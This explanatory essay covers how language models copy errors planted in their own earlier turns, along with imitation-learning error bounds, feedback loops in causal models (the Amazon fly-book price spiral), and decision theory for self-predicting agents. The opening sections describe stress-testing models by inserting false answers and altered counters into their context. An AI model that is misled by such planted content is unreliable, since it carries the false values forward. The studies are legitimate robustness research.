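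*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turns and then asked the same question again. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on problems about shapes fell by an average of 37%. Much of this effect seems to be copying. Among seven smaller models that had seen ten such turns, at least 75% of the wrong answers on a science test were the planted one. Copying is a narrower fault than self-conditioning in the running sum, where the next total is normally different from the last.

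### Keeping only the recent turns

Sinha and colleagues also tried deleting all but the most recent turns, and Gemma 3 12B did better the fewer turns they kept. The task allows this because each total is

new total = previous total + number for the current word.

Once the previous total is known, older totals add no information about what the next should be, so the Markov assumption holds for the task. It doesn't hold for the model if its state is defined as only the previous total, because two contexts ending in the same total can lead to different error rates when one contains more earlier mistakes. Trimming the context brings what the model reads closer to what the task requires, but it also makes the context shorter, so the improvement can't all be attributed to removing errors.

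The remedy fails if the task needs something from further back. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a study from October 2026, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking switched off. For each record the model had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one, and flag any code that had appeared before, sometimes 300 records earlier. A window of 50 records would make those distant repeats impossible to spot. (Even with the whole ledger in context, the model missed 28 of 160 repeats at distances of 150 and 300 on one of the two machines used.)

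Trimming can also remove text that the model relies on. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a message into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. On the better of two services, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. The formula gives 14% for p = 0.99, but it would give 62% for a p of about 0.9975, so the result is consistent with the formula. Another 71 runs on that service, some of them abandoned development runs, never produced a code. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20%.

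The model succeeded far less often when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the context. Moving the same words from the model's reasoning channel into its visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. So a model can fail even when its context contains everything the task needs, perhaps because it depends on its earlier reasoning being in a particular place.

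Finally, the recent turns may be wrong. Serval added 10 to the ledger counter in one of the model's own past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and never corrected it. Every later step added one correctly, so scoring each update separately would show no errors in those steps. This is a different problem from self-conditioning, and trimming doesn't help because the false value is in the latest line.

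Inherited errors are common in practical work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, 52% of GPT-5.4's failures were of kinds specific to long tasks. Across the models tested, the most common of these was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It classified 35 as failures that could have been fixed by restoring an agent's state to just before the error, and 56 as failures caused by a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

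Serval tested a different remedy, stating the correct count just before every new message. This corrected the altered counter within two steps in all 20 runs. It also worked against a harder disturbance, a block of irrelevant text before each record. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone. It failed in none when the correct count followed that text, and in 19 when neutral words of the same length followed it instead. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

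The correct count came from a program that already had it, so the remedy needs a trustworthy record outside the model. Adding other text to help the model can cause errors. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine without added text, but it failed in 6 of 8 runs when Serval repeated the task's rules before every record. These results come from one small model and a very simple counter, and Serval did not test whether they hold with thinking switched on.

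### Copying a driver who never leaves the lane

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert, had studied a related problem long before. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge of the road. A small steering error takes the car to a position that the recordings do not cover, where another error is more likely.

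Let ε be the chance of an error per step in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. In the worst case the program gets every step wrong after its first error, so a first error at step t leads to T − t + 1 mistakes. Weighting each of these totals by ε and adding them up gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 that is about 5, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²ε as the general upper limit on the extra loss, and notes that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

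The remedy, DAgger, lets the program drive while the expert says what the right action would be at each step, as in the training that prevents self-delusion. The trainer adds the expert's choices to the data, retrains the program and repeats. The limit on the total penalty becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can quickly steer back to the middle, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one.

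Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that when a program learns from recordings alone, the squared growth depends partly on how the trainer scores errors. They use the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability given to the expert's action, which is also the usual loss for training language models. This loss, summed over a recording, equals −log of the probability of the whole recording, so the program learns to match whole sequences. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program uses one rule for all steps and is flexible enough to represent the expert, the program's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. If the total possible reward also stays fixed as the task gets longer, the guarantee does not worsen with length.

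The condition about flexibility matters because a language model trained on text from the whole internet may well be unable to represent its target exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by comparing the trained model's error with that of the best model available to it. For any training method that adds up separate losses for each token, the ratio between the two errors can grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A method that avoids this growth exists in principle, but it is impractical to compute. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length when actions are continuous, as steering angles are.

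These results don't directly explain self-conditioning. A steering error moves the car and can make the next decision harder, whereas adding 7 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to the right one. But in both cases it may help to train a model on the situations its own mistakes create, and where those mistakes come from seems to matter. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models improved little, even on simple tasks, because their own errors differed from the artificial ones. Even when they noticed a mistake, they often repeated it.

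Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on conversations that contained planted wrong answers. In tests with errors planted in earlier turns, the accuracy of these models was on average 43% higher than that of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts at a problem, where the earlier mistakes were the model's own.

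## Two pricing programs that react to each other

In 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Sellers were offering fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes checking the page repeatedly until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

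Each rule makes some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Bordeebook probably had no copy and needed to charge enough to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it. But neither program had an upper limit on its price. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

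### A solution that the prices move away from

Write p for profnath's price and b for bordeebook's. The two rules are

p = 0.9983b

b = 1.270589p.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = 1.2684p, which is true only if p = 0. Treated as simultaneous equations, the rules therefore have exactly one solution, in which both sellers charge zero for the book.

Applied once a day, the rules together multiply the price by 1.2684, so any positive price moves away from the fixed point at zero and doubles about every three days. The rules fit Eisen's figures closely. Starting from the $3,536,675.57 that bordeebook was charging on the second day, eight rounds bring the price almost exactly to the peak.

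If bordeebook had instead charged 0.99 times profnath's price, the feedback strength would have been about 0.988 and both prices would have drifted down towards zero. The simultaneous equations have the same single solution in both cases, so solving them doesn't show whether prices will collapse or explode.

In a causal graph of the two prices, each price has an arrow to the other. In a graph without cycles, a reasoner can work out causes before effects, and the equations determine every value. A cycle has no first variable, so solving the equations gives only prices that are consistent with each other. The reasoner needs more information to tell whether the programs will reach those prices.

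For these programs, the simultaneous equations correctly predict the result of an intervention that fixes one price, although they fail when neither price is fixed. To set p to $106.23, we delete the first equation and keep the second, which gives b = $134.97, the price bordeebook charged after profnath's reset.

### Why a regression gives 0.8 and an intervention gives 0.5

Now take two programs that react less strongly, and let X and Y be their prices measured from the usual level:

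X = 0.5Y + e₁

Y = 0.5X + e₂.

The disturbances e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. One trip round the loop multiplies a change by 0.25, so the prices settle as long as the disturbances stay put for a while. Solving the equations gives the settled prices:

X = (e₁ + 0.5e₂) / 0.75

Y = (0.5e₁ + e₂) / 0.75.

An analyst records many such pairs and fits a line that predicts Y from X. The line's slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the analyst sets X instead, this replaces the first equation but leaves the second unchanged, so raising X by 1 raises Y by only 0.5.

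The other 0.3 comes from e₂. A high e₂ raises Y, and the higher Y raises X, so a high X is evidence that e₂ was high. A regression of e₂ on X has slope 0.3, and since Y = 0.5X + e₂, a regression of Y on X has slope 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. In effect, e₂ is a confounder that reaches X through Y, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

The error can also hide an effect. If the second program reacts with −0.5 and the first still reacts with 0.5, the regression slope is exactly zero. The analyst would conclude that the programs don't react to each other, although setting X would still change Y.

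If the disturbances are normally distributed, a model with no loop, Y = 0.8X + noise, fits the original records equally well. Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that an association may come from a direct effect, a hidden common cause or feedback at equilibrium.

The analyst can still recover 0.5 without setting any prices if they have a record of a variable that enters only the first equation, such as the first seller's costs. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Once the loop has settled, raising e₁ by 1 raises X by 1.33 and Y by 0.67, and the ratio of Y's increase to X's is 0.5.

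### Reading independences off a graph

With more than two variables, it helps to know which ones a graph makes independent before putting in any numbers. For graphs without cycles, a test called d-separation finds every independence that follows from the causal Markov condition. To check whether A and B are independent given C, which may be one variable, several or none:

1. Delete every variable except A, B, C and whatever affects them, directly or indirectly.
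2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that directly affect the same variable.
3. Replace all arrows with plain lines.

If every path from A to B now passes through C, then C d-separates A from B, so A and B are independent given C. In the barometer graph, the only path from the reading to the weather passes through the pressure. The second step deals with common effects. Suppose a lamp lights when two coins match. The coins are independent, but anyone who sees the lamp can work out one coin from the other.

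In *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, Pearl and Dechter (1996) claimed that the test also works for graphs with cycles under three conditions. Each variable must have finitely many possible values, the disturbances must be independent, and the equations must have exactly one solution for every combination of disturbances. Earlier work had shown that the test works for linear equations with normally distributed disturbances.

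A footnote in their paper treats having a unique solution as equivalent to being stable, because a system with two possible states under the same disturbances could jump between them after a small push. This argument shows only that a stable system has a unique solution. The converse is false, since the book prices had a unique solution and were not stable.

### Neal's counterexample

Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, disproved the claim with a network of seven variables, one of which is dispensable. In the remaining six, every variable is 0 or 1:

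- A and B are fair coin flips.
- C copies D, and D copies C.
- E and F depend on A, B and C. If an even number of those three are 1, E and F are both 0. If an odd number are 1, E has to be the opposite of F, while F has to equal E.

The argument takes five steps.

1. C and D must agree, but their own equations allow both 0 and 1.
2. If an odd number of A, B and C are 1, no values of E and F satisfy their equations. Any solution of the whole system therefore has an even number.
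3. This forces C to be 0 when the coins match and 1 when they differ. Each outcome of the coins leaves exactly one solution, as Pearl and Dechter require.
4. Now test A and B given C. E and F affect none of these three, so the first step of the test deletes them. That leaves A and B with no lines at all, and the test counts them as independent given C.
5. But when C is 0 the coins match, and when C is 1 they differ. Anyone who knows C can work out B from A.

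The proof dropped the equations of all variables downstream of the variables in question, on the grounds that such equations cannot restrict anything upstream. But here the equations for E and F restrict C. Forcing coin A to the other side would even change C, although no chain of arrows leads from A to C.

Actual programs that followed these rules would behave differently. If C and D start at 0, they keep copying each other's 0 whatever the coins show. If the coins then differ, E and F flip back and forth forever. A solution exists, but the process doesn't reach it, and the same was true of the book prices.

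Pearl suggested to Neal that the problem could be fixed by also requiring that some order of updating the variables, each from its own causes, leads to the solution from every starting point. Neal accepts that d-separation holds under this extra condition, but someone has to check the condition, which Neal thinks makes cyclic graphs less attractive.

### Solving the system in parts

In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) put conditions on parts of the system instead. A group of variables is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the variables outside the group and almost every value of the disturbances. Neal's network as a whole is uniquely solvable, but C and D as a group are not, because two solutions fit their equations.

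They state that d-separation gives correct independences if the whole model is uniquely solvable and at least one of the following holds:

- The graph has no cycles.
- The variables are discrete, and every group that contains all of its own causes is uniquely solvable. This corrects Pearl and Dechter's theorem.
- The equations are linear, each contains a disturbance, and the disturbances have a continuous distribution with a density.

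Other models need σ-separation, a more cautious test than d-separation. In d-separation, a known variable blocks any path through it unless both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. A variable with both arrows pointing into it blocks the path only if it and everything it affects are unknown.

σ-separation changes one part of this. A known variable that would block a path under d-separation now does so only if one of its arrows along the path leads out of its own loop. (Two variables belong to the same loop if the arrows lead from each to the other.) Bongers and colleagues state that σ-separation gives correct independences whenever the whole model and each loop, taken as a group, are uniquely solvable. The idea behind the proof is to replace each loop with its solution, which leaves a graph without cycles.

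One of their examples shows the difference, and it translates into prices. Two sellers choose multipliers M and N independently at random, and their prices P and Q satisfy

P = MQ + e₁

Q = NP + e₂.

M and N are dependent given both prices, P and Q, but d-separation implies that they are independent. Under d-separation, P blocks the path M → P → Q ← N, and Q blocks the only other path, M → P ← Q ← N. Under σ-separation, P does not block the first path, because its arrow leads to Q in the same loop. Q doesn't block it either, because both arrows point into Q and Q is known. σ-separation therefore does not imply that M and N are independent.

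The density of the prices given the multipliers shows why. If f₁ and f₂ are the densities of the disturbances, it is

f₁(P − MQ) × f₂(Q − NP) × |1 − MN|.

Once the prices are known, the first factor depends only on M and the second only on N, but the third depends on both. MN is the loop's feedback strength, and the third factor corrects for how much the loop stretches or squeezes the disturbances. In a linear model the multipliers are constants, so this factor is also constant and causes no problem. With discrete variables there are no densities to correct, so the factor doesn't arise.

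Using σ-separation everywhere would be safe, but Claassen and Mooij (2023) point out in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* that it is too weak for linear or discrete models, where d-separation may reveal further independences. They add that researchers often approximate nonlinear systems by linear ones, so the complications of the linear case are likely to arise for nonlinear systems too.

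All these theorems are about the solution of the equations, which a system may never reach. The book-price equations are uniquely solvable for every group of variables. Bongers and colleagues call such models simple and prove that they keep most of the convenient properties of models without cycles, even after interventions. But the solution was zero, while the actual price was in the millions. In the example with random multipliers, repeated repricing would diverge whenever MN is above 1 or below −1. With the standard normal distribution that Bongers and colleagues use, this happens in about a fifth of draws.

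### Models with no solution or several

An intervention can remove a solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with three variables:

X = Y + e₁

Y = X + Z + e₂

Z = −X + e₃.

X and Y can represent two sellers' prices, and Z an adjustment that counteracts the loop more strongly as X rises. The system has one solution, with Y = e₂ + e₃. If somebody fixes Z at 1, the remaining equations have a solution only when e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero. Each round of repricing would instead add 1 + e₁ + e₂ to the prices, without end. Anyone who treated Z as an unimportant detail would not have foreseen this from records of the steady system.

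Even when Z works normally, the outcome depends on when X, Y and Z update. If X updates first, then Z, then Y, the prices settle by the second round. If all three update at once, each using the others' last values, any error changes sign and eventually grows by about 32% per step.

When a model has several solutions, its equations do not determine how likely each one is. A forecast that affects its own outcome can have the same problem, because more than one forecast may come true if announced. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, propose a rule for models whose variables have finitely many values. They cut the loop, feed in a value chosen uniformly at random, and keep only the runs in which the same value comes back. The frequencies among those runs are the model's probabilities. If two pricing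 programs only copy each other and have ten possible prices, each price gets probability 1/10.

They also define p-separation, which holds if there is at least one way of cutting the loops that gives d-separation once the reasoner treats it as known that the values fed in match the values that came back. They prove that p-separation never gives a false independence in a finite model that has a solution for at least some disturbances. Where p-separation fails, some model on the same graph has a dependence.

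But the rule can change the probabilities of events outside the loop. In another of their examples, each program copies or reverses the other's bit depending on its own coin toss. If the coins agree, there are two solutions, and if they differ, there are none. The rule discards every run without a solution, so the coins always agree in the runs that remain, even if two people tossed them in different rooms.

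Ferradini and colleagues explain that the loop acts like a known common effect of the coins. That may suit the causal loops that some physicists study in general relativity, which are among the cases they have in mind, but it doesn't describe programs running on a server. In running programs, fair coins would differ half the time, and the bits would then keep flipping. Two programs that copy each other would stay at their starting price, so a log of that price would be more useful than a uniform guess.

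### Unrolling the loop in time

If each day has its own variables, the prices form a chain without cycles, b₀ → p₁ → b₁ → p₂ and so on, and the equations always have exactly one solution for a given starting price. With independent disturbances, d-separation works again, and so does the product formula for the joint distribution. The chain also gets the book prices right, because it includes the starting price and lets the numbers grow. (If a loop runs through an agent's prediction of its own choice, there may be no such series of events to unroll.)

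Unrolling also requires the analyst to specify how long an intervention lasts. In the system with reactions of 0.5, raising X by 1 for a single round raises Y by 0.5 in the next round and X by 0.25 in the round after that, and then the effect fades. Keeping X raised by 1 keeps Y 0.5 higher for as long as the intervention continues.

The drawback is that somebody has to take measurements as often as the loop repeats. Eisen first checked the page twice, a day apart, and in that time profnath's price rose from $1.73 million to nearly $2.8 million. It had grown by a factor of about 1.61, or 1.2684 squared, so two rounds had passed. The gap between the sellers' prices also shrank from more than $400,000 to less than $5,000, because on the second visit profnath had just changed its price and bordeebook had not yet responded.

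Slow measurement can do worse than miss a round. Let the two programs with reactions of 0.5 update together, with fresh disturbances every round:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + e₁

Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Xₜ + e₂.

The same process then gives three different answers, depending on the records:

| Records | Regression | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Next Y on present X | 0.5 |
| Every second round | Next recorded Y on present X | 0 |
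| Averages over many rounds | Average Y on average X | close to 0.8 |

Recording prices every round gives the true effect of setting X, which is 0.5. Recording them every second round makes the two programs look unrelated, because in two rounds an influence that starts at X travels to Y and back to X, so each price seems to depend only on its own past. Averages over many rounds give a slope of 0.8 again. When the loop is stable, shifting a long series by one round hardly changes its average, so the averages almost satisfy the simultaneous equations. An analyst who has only monthly averages therefore has to use the cyclic model, and needs an experiment or a record of one seller's costs to recover the 0.5.

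## An investor that chooses by consulting a model of its own choice

An investor has one dollar and may invest any part of it. An investment of *a* dollars pays out √*a* dollars, and the investor keeps whatever it did not invest. The investor uses a model of this payout rule to calculate how much money it would have after each possible investment. That amount is 1 − *a* + √*a*, which is highest at *a* = 0.25. The investor therefore invests 25 cents, gets 50 cents back and ends up with $1.25.

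The investor consults a model of the payout that exists before it chooses, so no arrow in the causal graph runs backwards in time, even though the investment seems to depend on its own result. The payout rule affects the investment through the model, and both the rule and the investment affect the payout. The graph has no cycle, unlike the graph of the two pricing programs.

Suppose another investor puts in 25 cents out of habit, without any model. As long as the payout rule stays the same, the two leave identical records, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. Now the rule changes to pay 50 cents whatever the investment. Once the calculating investor learns of the change, it stops investing and ends up with $1.50, while the habitual investor still puts in 25 cents and ends up with $1.25.

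If the payout rule has changed in the past, the records will show how the calculating investor responded, but they will mislead an analyst about how investment affects the payout. Let the payout be r√a, where a is the investment and r varies from year to year between 0 and 2. The calculating investor puts in r²/4 and gets back r²/2, so the payout is always twice the investment. An analyst who fits a line to these records would expect an extra cent of investment to bring in two cents. In fact it would bring in about one, because the investor stops when investing more would no longer be profitable. The payout rule is a confounder, since a higher r raises both the investment and the payout.

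### Finding an agent by changing the rules

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of test into a general procedure. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The ordinary graph is choice → position → cheese. They add a mechanism node for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the usual place of the cheese.

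1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed and see what responds. At first, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, this falls to 0.30 and the mouse switches to going left. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse lands on its chosen side only a quarter of the time, the probability also falls to 0.30, and the mouse goes left in the hope of slipping. The graph therefore gets an arrow to the decision rule from each of the other two mechanisms.
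2. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to something else. The cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut there, and its arrow stays.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops responding to the cheese as well, so it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese its goal.

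The experimenter has to keep each change in place long enough for the mouse to learn about it. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the move affects whether the mouse eats but not how it chooses.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces once that policy is frozen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations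 to evolve warmer fur. They rank language models high on this scale, partly because a prompt can teach the models new things.

The procedure can also correct a badly drawn graph. In one type of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic corresponds to the investor's model, and the actor to the part that chooses. If the critic's predictions stay fixed while the world changes, the actor does not respond, so a modeller might not treat the actor as an agent. The resulting graph wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. The procedure identifies both as agents, because the actor adapts to the critic and the critic adapts to the world.

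Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right graph, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally after every change. If a person and a robot share the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent. Its labels also depend on the choice of variables. If the cheese is left out of the graph, the mouse's position looks like its goal. In a comment on the forum post *Discovering Agents*, a reader adds that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which makes it harder to distinguish a one-off change from a change of mechanism. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a system has a model, because an investor that looked up the best investment in a printed table would pass for every payout rule in the table.

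### An action the investor is certain it will not take

So far, the investor's model has covered only the payout from each investment. A model that predicts the whole record would also predict the investments. Suppose the investor has never invested anything, and its model has become certain that it never will. Then

P(payout | invest) = P(payout and invest) / P(invest) = 0/0.

The laws of probability require only that P(payout | invest) × P(invest) equal P(payout and invest). When P(invest) is zero, any value of P(payout | invest) satisfies this. The investor could therefore believe that it would lose any money it invested, keep its dollar, and never find out that 25 cents would have brought in 50. A bookmaker couldn't exploit this belief, because a bet on what happens if the investor invests is void when it doesn't.

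### Taking five dollars instead of ten

When an agent reasons by proof, a belief like this can cause the choice that keeps the belief from being tested. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this in *Embedded Agency* with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

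An agent with enough time to search will take the $5, even though this setup looks safe. Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
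4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, which means that it can prove this sentence.
5. Löb's theorem states that a system of logic that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The argument is valid, and S is true. The agent goes wrong by using S to predict what it would get for taking the $10. "If I take $10, I get $10" is equally true and would have led it to the better choice. As with 0/0, the rules allow any consequence for an action that the agent doesn't take.

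The agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first and acts on the first complete comparison it finds, it will take the $10, because the correct comparison is easy to prove here. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to analyse. In a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

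A person who is sure they will take the $10 might have an equally strange belief about the other option, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This belief is harmless because it counts against the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant are more puzzled by how any agent that knows its own choice should evaluate the alternatives than worried that future machines will pick the smaller bill.

### Four ways to evaluate the alternative

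An intervention solves the five-and-ten problem if someone supplies a graph in which the agent's action is a separate variable. In that graph, do(take $10) separates the action from the reasoning that produces it and leaves the payment rule unchanged, so the answer is $10. The same correction fixed the imitating agent's self-delusion, though there it applied to a past action instead of a future one. But an agent that is part of its world has to find the boundary between its action and everything else itself, and that boundary may not be clear. If the same program is also running on a second machine, setting one output leaves the other unchanged, although two runs of a deterministic program on the same input can't differ. For an agent that knows its own code, an output other than the one the code produces is also a logical contradiction, and ordinary causal models don't cover contradictions.

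Forced exploration instead makes the agent occasionally take a random action, so that it gets evidence about every action. Over many similar games, it would learn that taking the $10 brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

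They object that a random action can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may excuse it as an anomaly, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if stealing were the agent's normal policy, the interviewer would not hire it.

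A less drastic idea is to have the agent keep some doubt about its own choice, since hardware can always fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the answer can still be absurd. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Say that the chance of damage making it go right and crash is one in a million, and the chance of it going right in working order, and arriving safely, is one in a billion. Then

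P(crash | right) = 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999.

The agent avoids a safe path because only a broken agent would normally take it. Doubt doesn't reliably help an agent that reasons by proof either. If it is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work for the case where it does.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a repair for spurious proofs, which requires that the agent be willing to defy any proof that it will take a particular action. Suppose the agent proved S. Under S, taking the $10 brings $0, but the world's code shows that it brings $10. Both can hold only if the agent takes the $5, so the agent could soon prove that it will take the $5. It would then defy that proof by taking the $10, making the conclusion false. A consistent logic therefore can't contain a proof of S that is short enough for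 the agent to find and use in this way. But the repair works by preventing the agent from proving what it will do. This removes one source of bad estimates but doesn't supply good ones, so an agent that relies on probabilities could still make the cosmic-ray mistake.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis in such an agent's model describes an entire universe, including the agent, and the agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations. It chooses by conditioning on each possible action and picking the one with the best expected result. Meulemans and colleagues prefer conditioning to intervention because it allows forms of cooperation that intervention rules out, and because it fits current sequence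 models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

Their results assume a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of uncertainty means the model gives every action some probability after every possible history. This holds if one of the model's hypotheses is that everything happens at random. A grain of truth means the model gives some probability to the universe the agent is actually in. With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its own actions and of its observations converge to the true probabilities. The agent in the prize-or-frog problem had no grain of truth, because in each of its hypotheses the box was chosen by an expert who knew where the prize was.

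A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the universe contains the agent, because an agent that plans using a list of hypotheses may be too complex to appear in any of them. Adding a hypothesis that describes the agent changes its plans, and the changed agent may again be missing from the list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this process has a fixed point, a predictor that averages over programs that can consult the predictor. No ordinary computer could run it, and in this version all agents must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They also extend an older construction that avoids the two restrictions on agents, but it can assign arbitrary predictions to programs that never finish.

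In repeated games where players see every move and know their own payoffs, agents that meet both assumptions come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gains 1 against an independent opponent, whatever that opponent does. But an exact copy will make the same choice, so an agent that conditions on its own action expects to gain 1 by cooperating with it. If the agent cares only about the current round, it should therefore cooperate when it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

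Suppose two identical agents each start with a probability of 0.1 that the opponent is a copy, and expect an independent opponent to match their move half the time. The odds that the opponent is a copy start at 1 to 9 and double after each matching move. Both agents defect for four rounds, which raises the odds to 16 to 9, and then start to cooperate. But if they think a fifth of independent opponents would always defect, the odds never rise above 5 to 9 while they defect, so they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove the general version of this threshold. They favour priors that make copies fairly likely, because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

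Someone who reasons by intervention will object that neither player's choice affects the other's, so defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues agree that there is no causal effect, but they count the choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. They also describe an agent that wrongly believes its own move causes the opponent to copy it. That agent also cooperates if it has suitable priors, so we can't tell from cooperation alone which belief an agent holds.

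As the agents become certain that they will cooperate, the probability of defecting falls to zero and the problem of 0/0 returns. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a limit. They take a series of models that each give defection some probability, let that probability shrink to zero, and see what the conditional probability approaches. The answer depends on the series:

- If the shrinking probability is for both players defecting, then P(other defects | I defect) = 1 throughout. Defecting would bring 1, so it is better to cooperate and get 2.
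- If it is for only the agent itself defecting, then P(other defects | I defect) = 0 throughout. Defecting would bring 3, so it is better to defect.

Both series end in the same model, which assigns probability 1 to both players cooperating. Its predictions therefore cannot determine whether cooperating is the right choice.

More experience may not settle the matter, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. The problem is worse when agents must also learn what rewards to expect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about the actions not taken. For example, an investor that never invests because it expects to lose everything can be in such an equilibrium, however large the payout would be. A broad prior gives an agent some reason to test such beliefs, but often not enough if the agent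 expects a catastrophe. Thompson sampling would make the agent explore more, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting that method to self-predicting agents for future work.

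## A bank-run forecast that can cause the bank run

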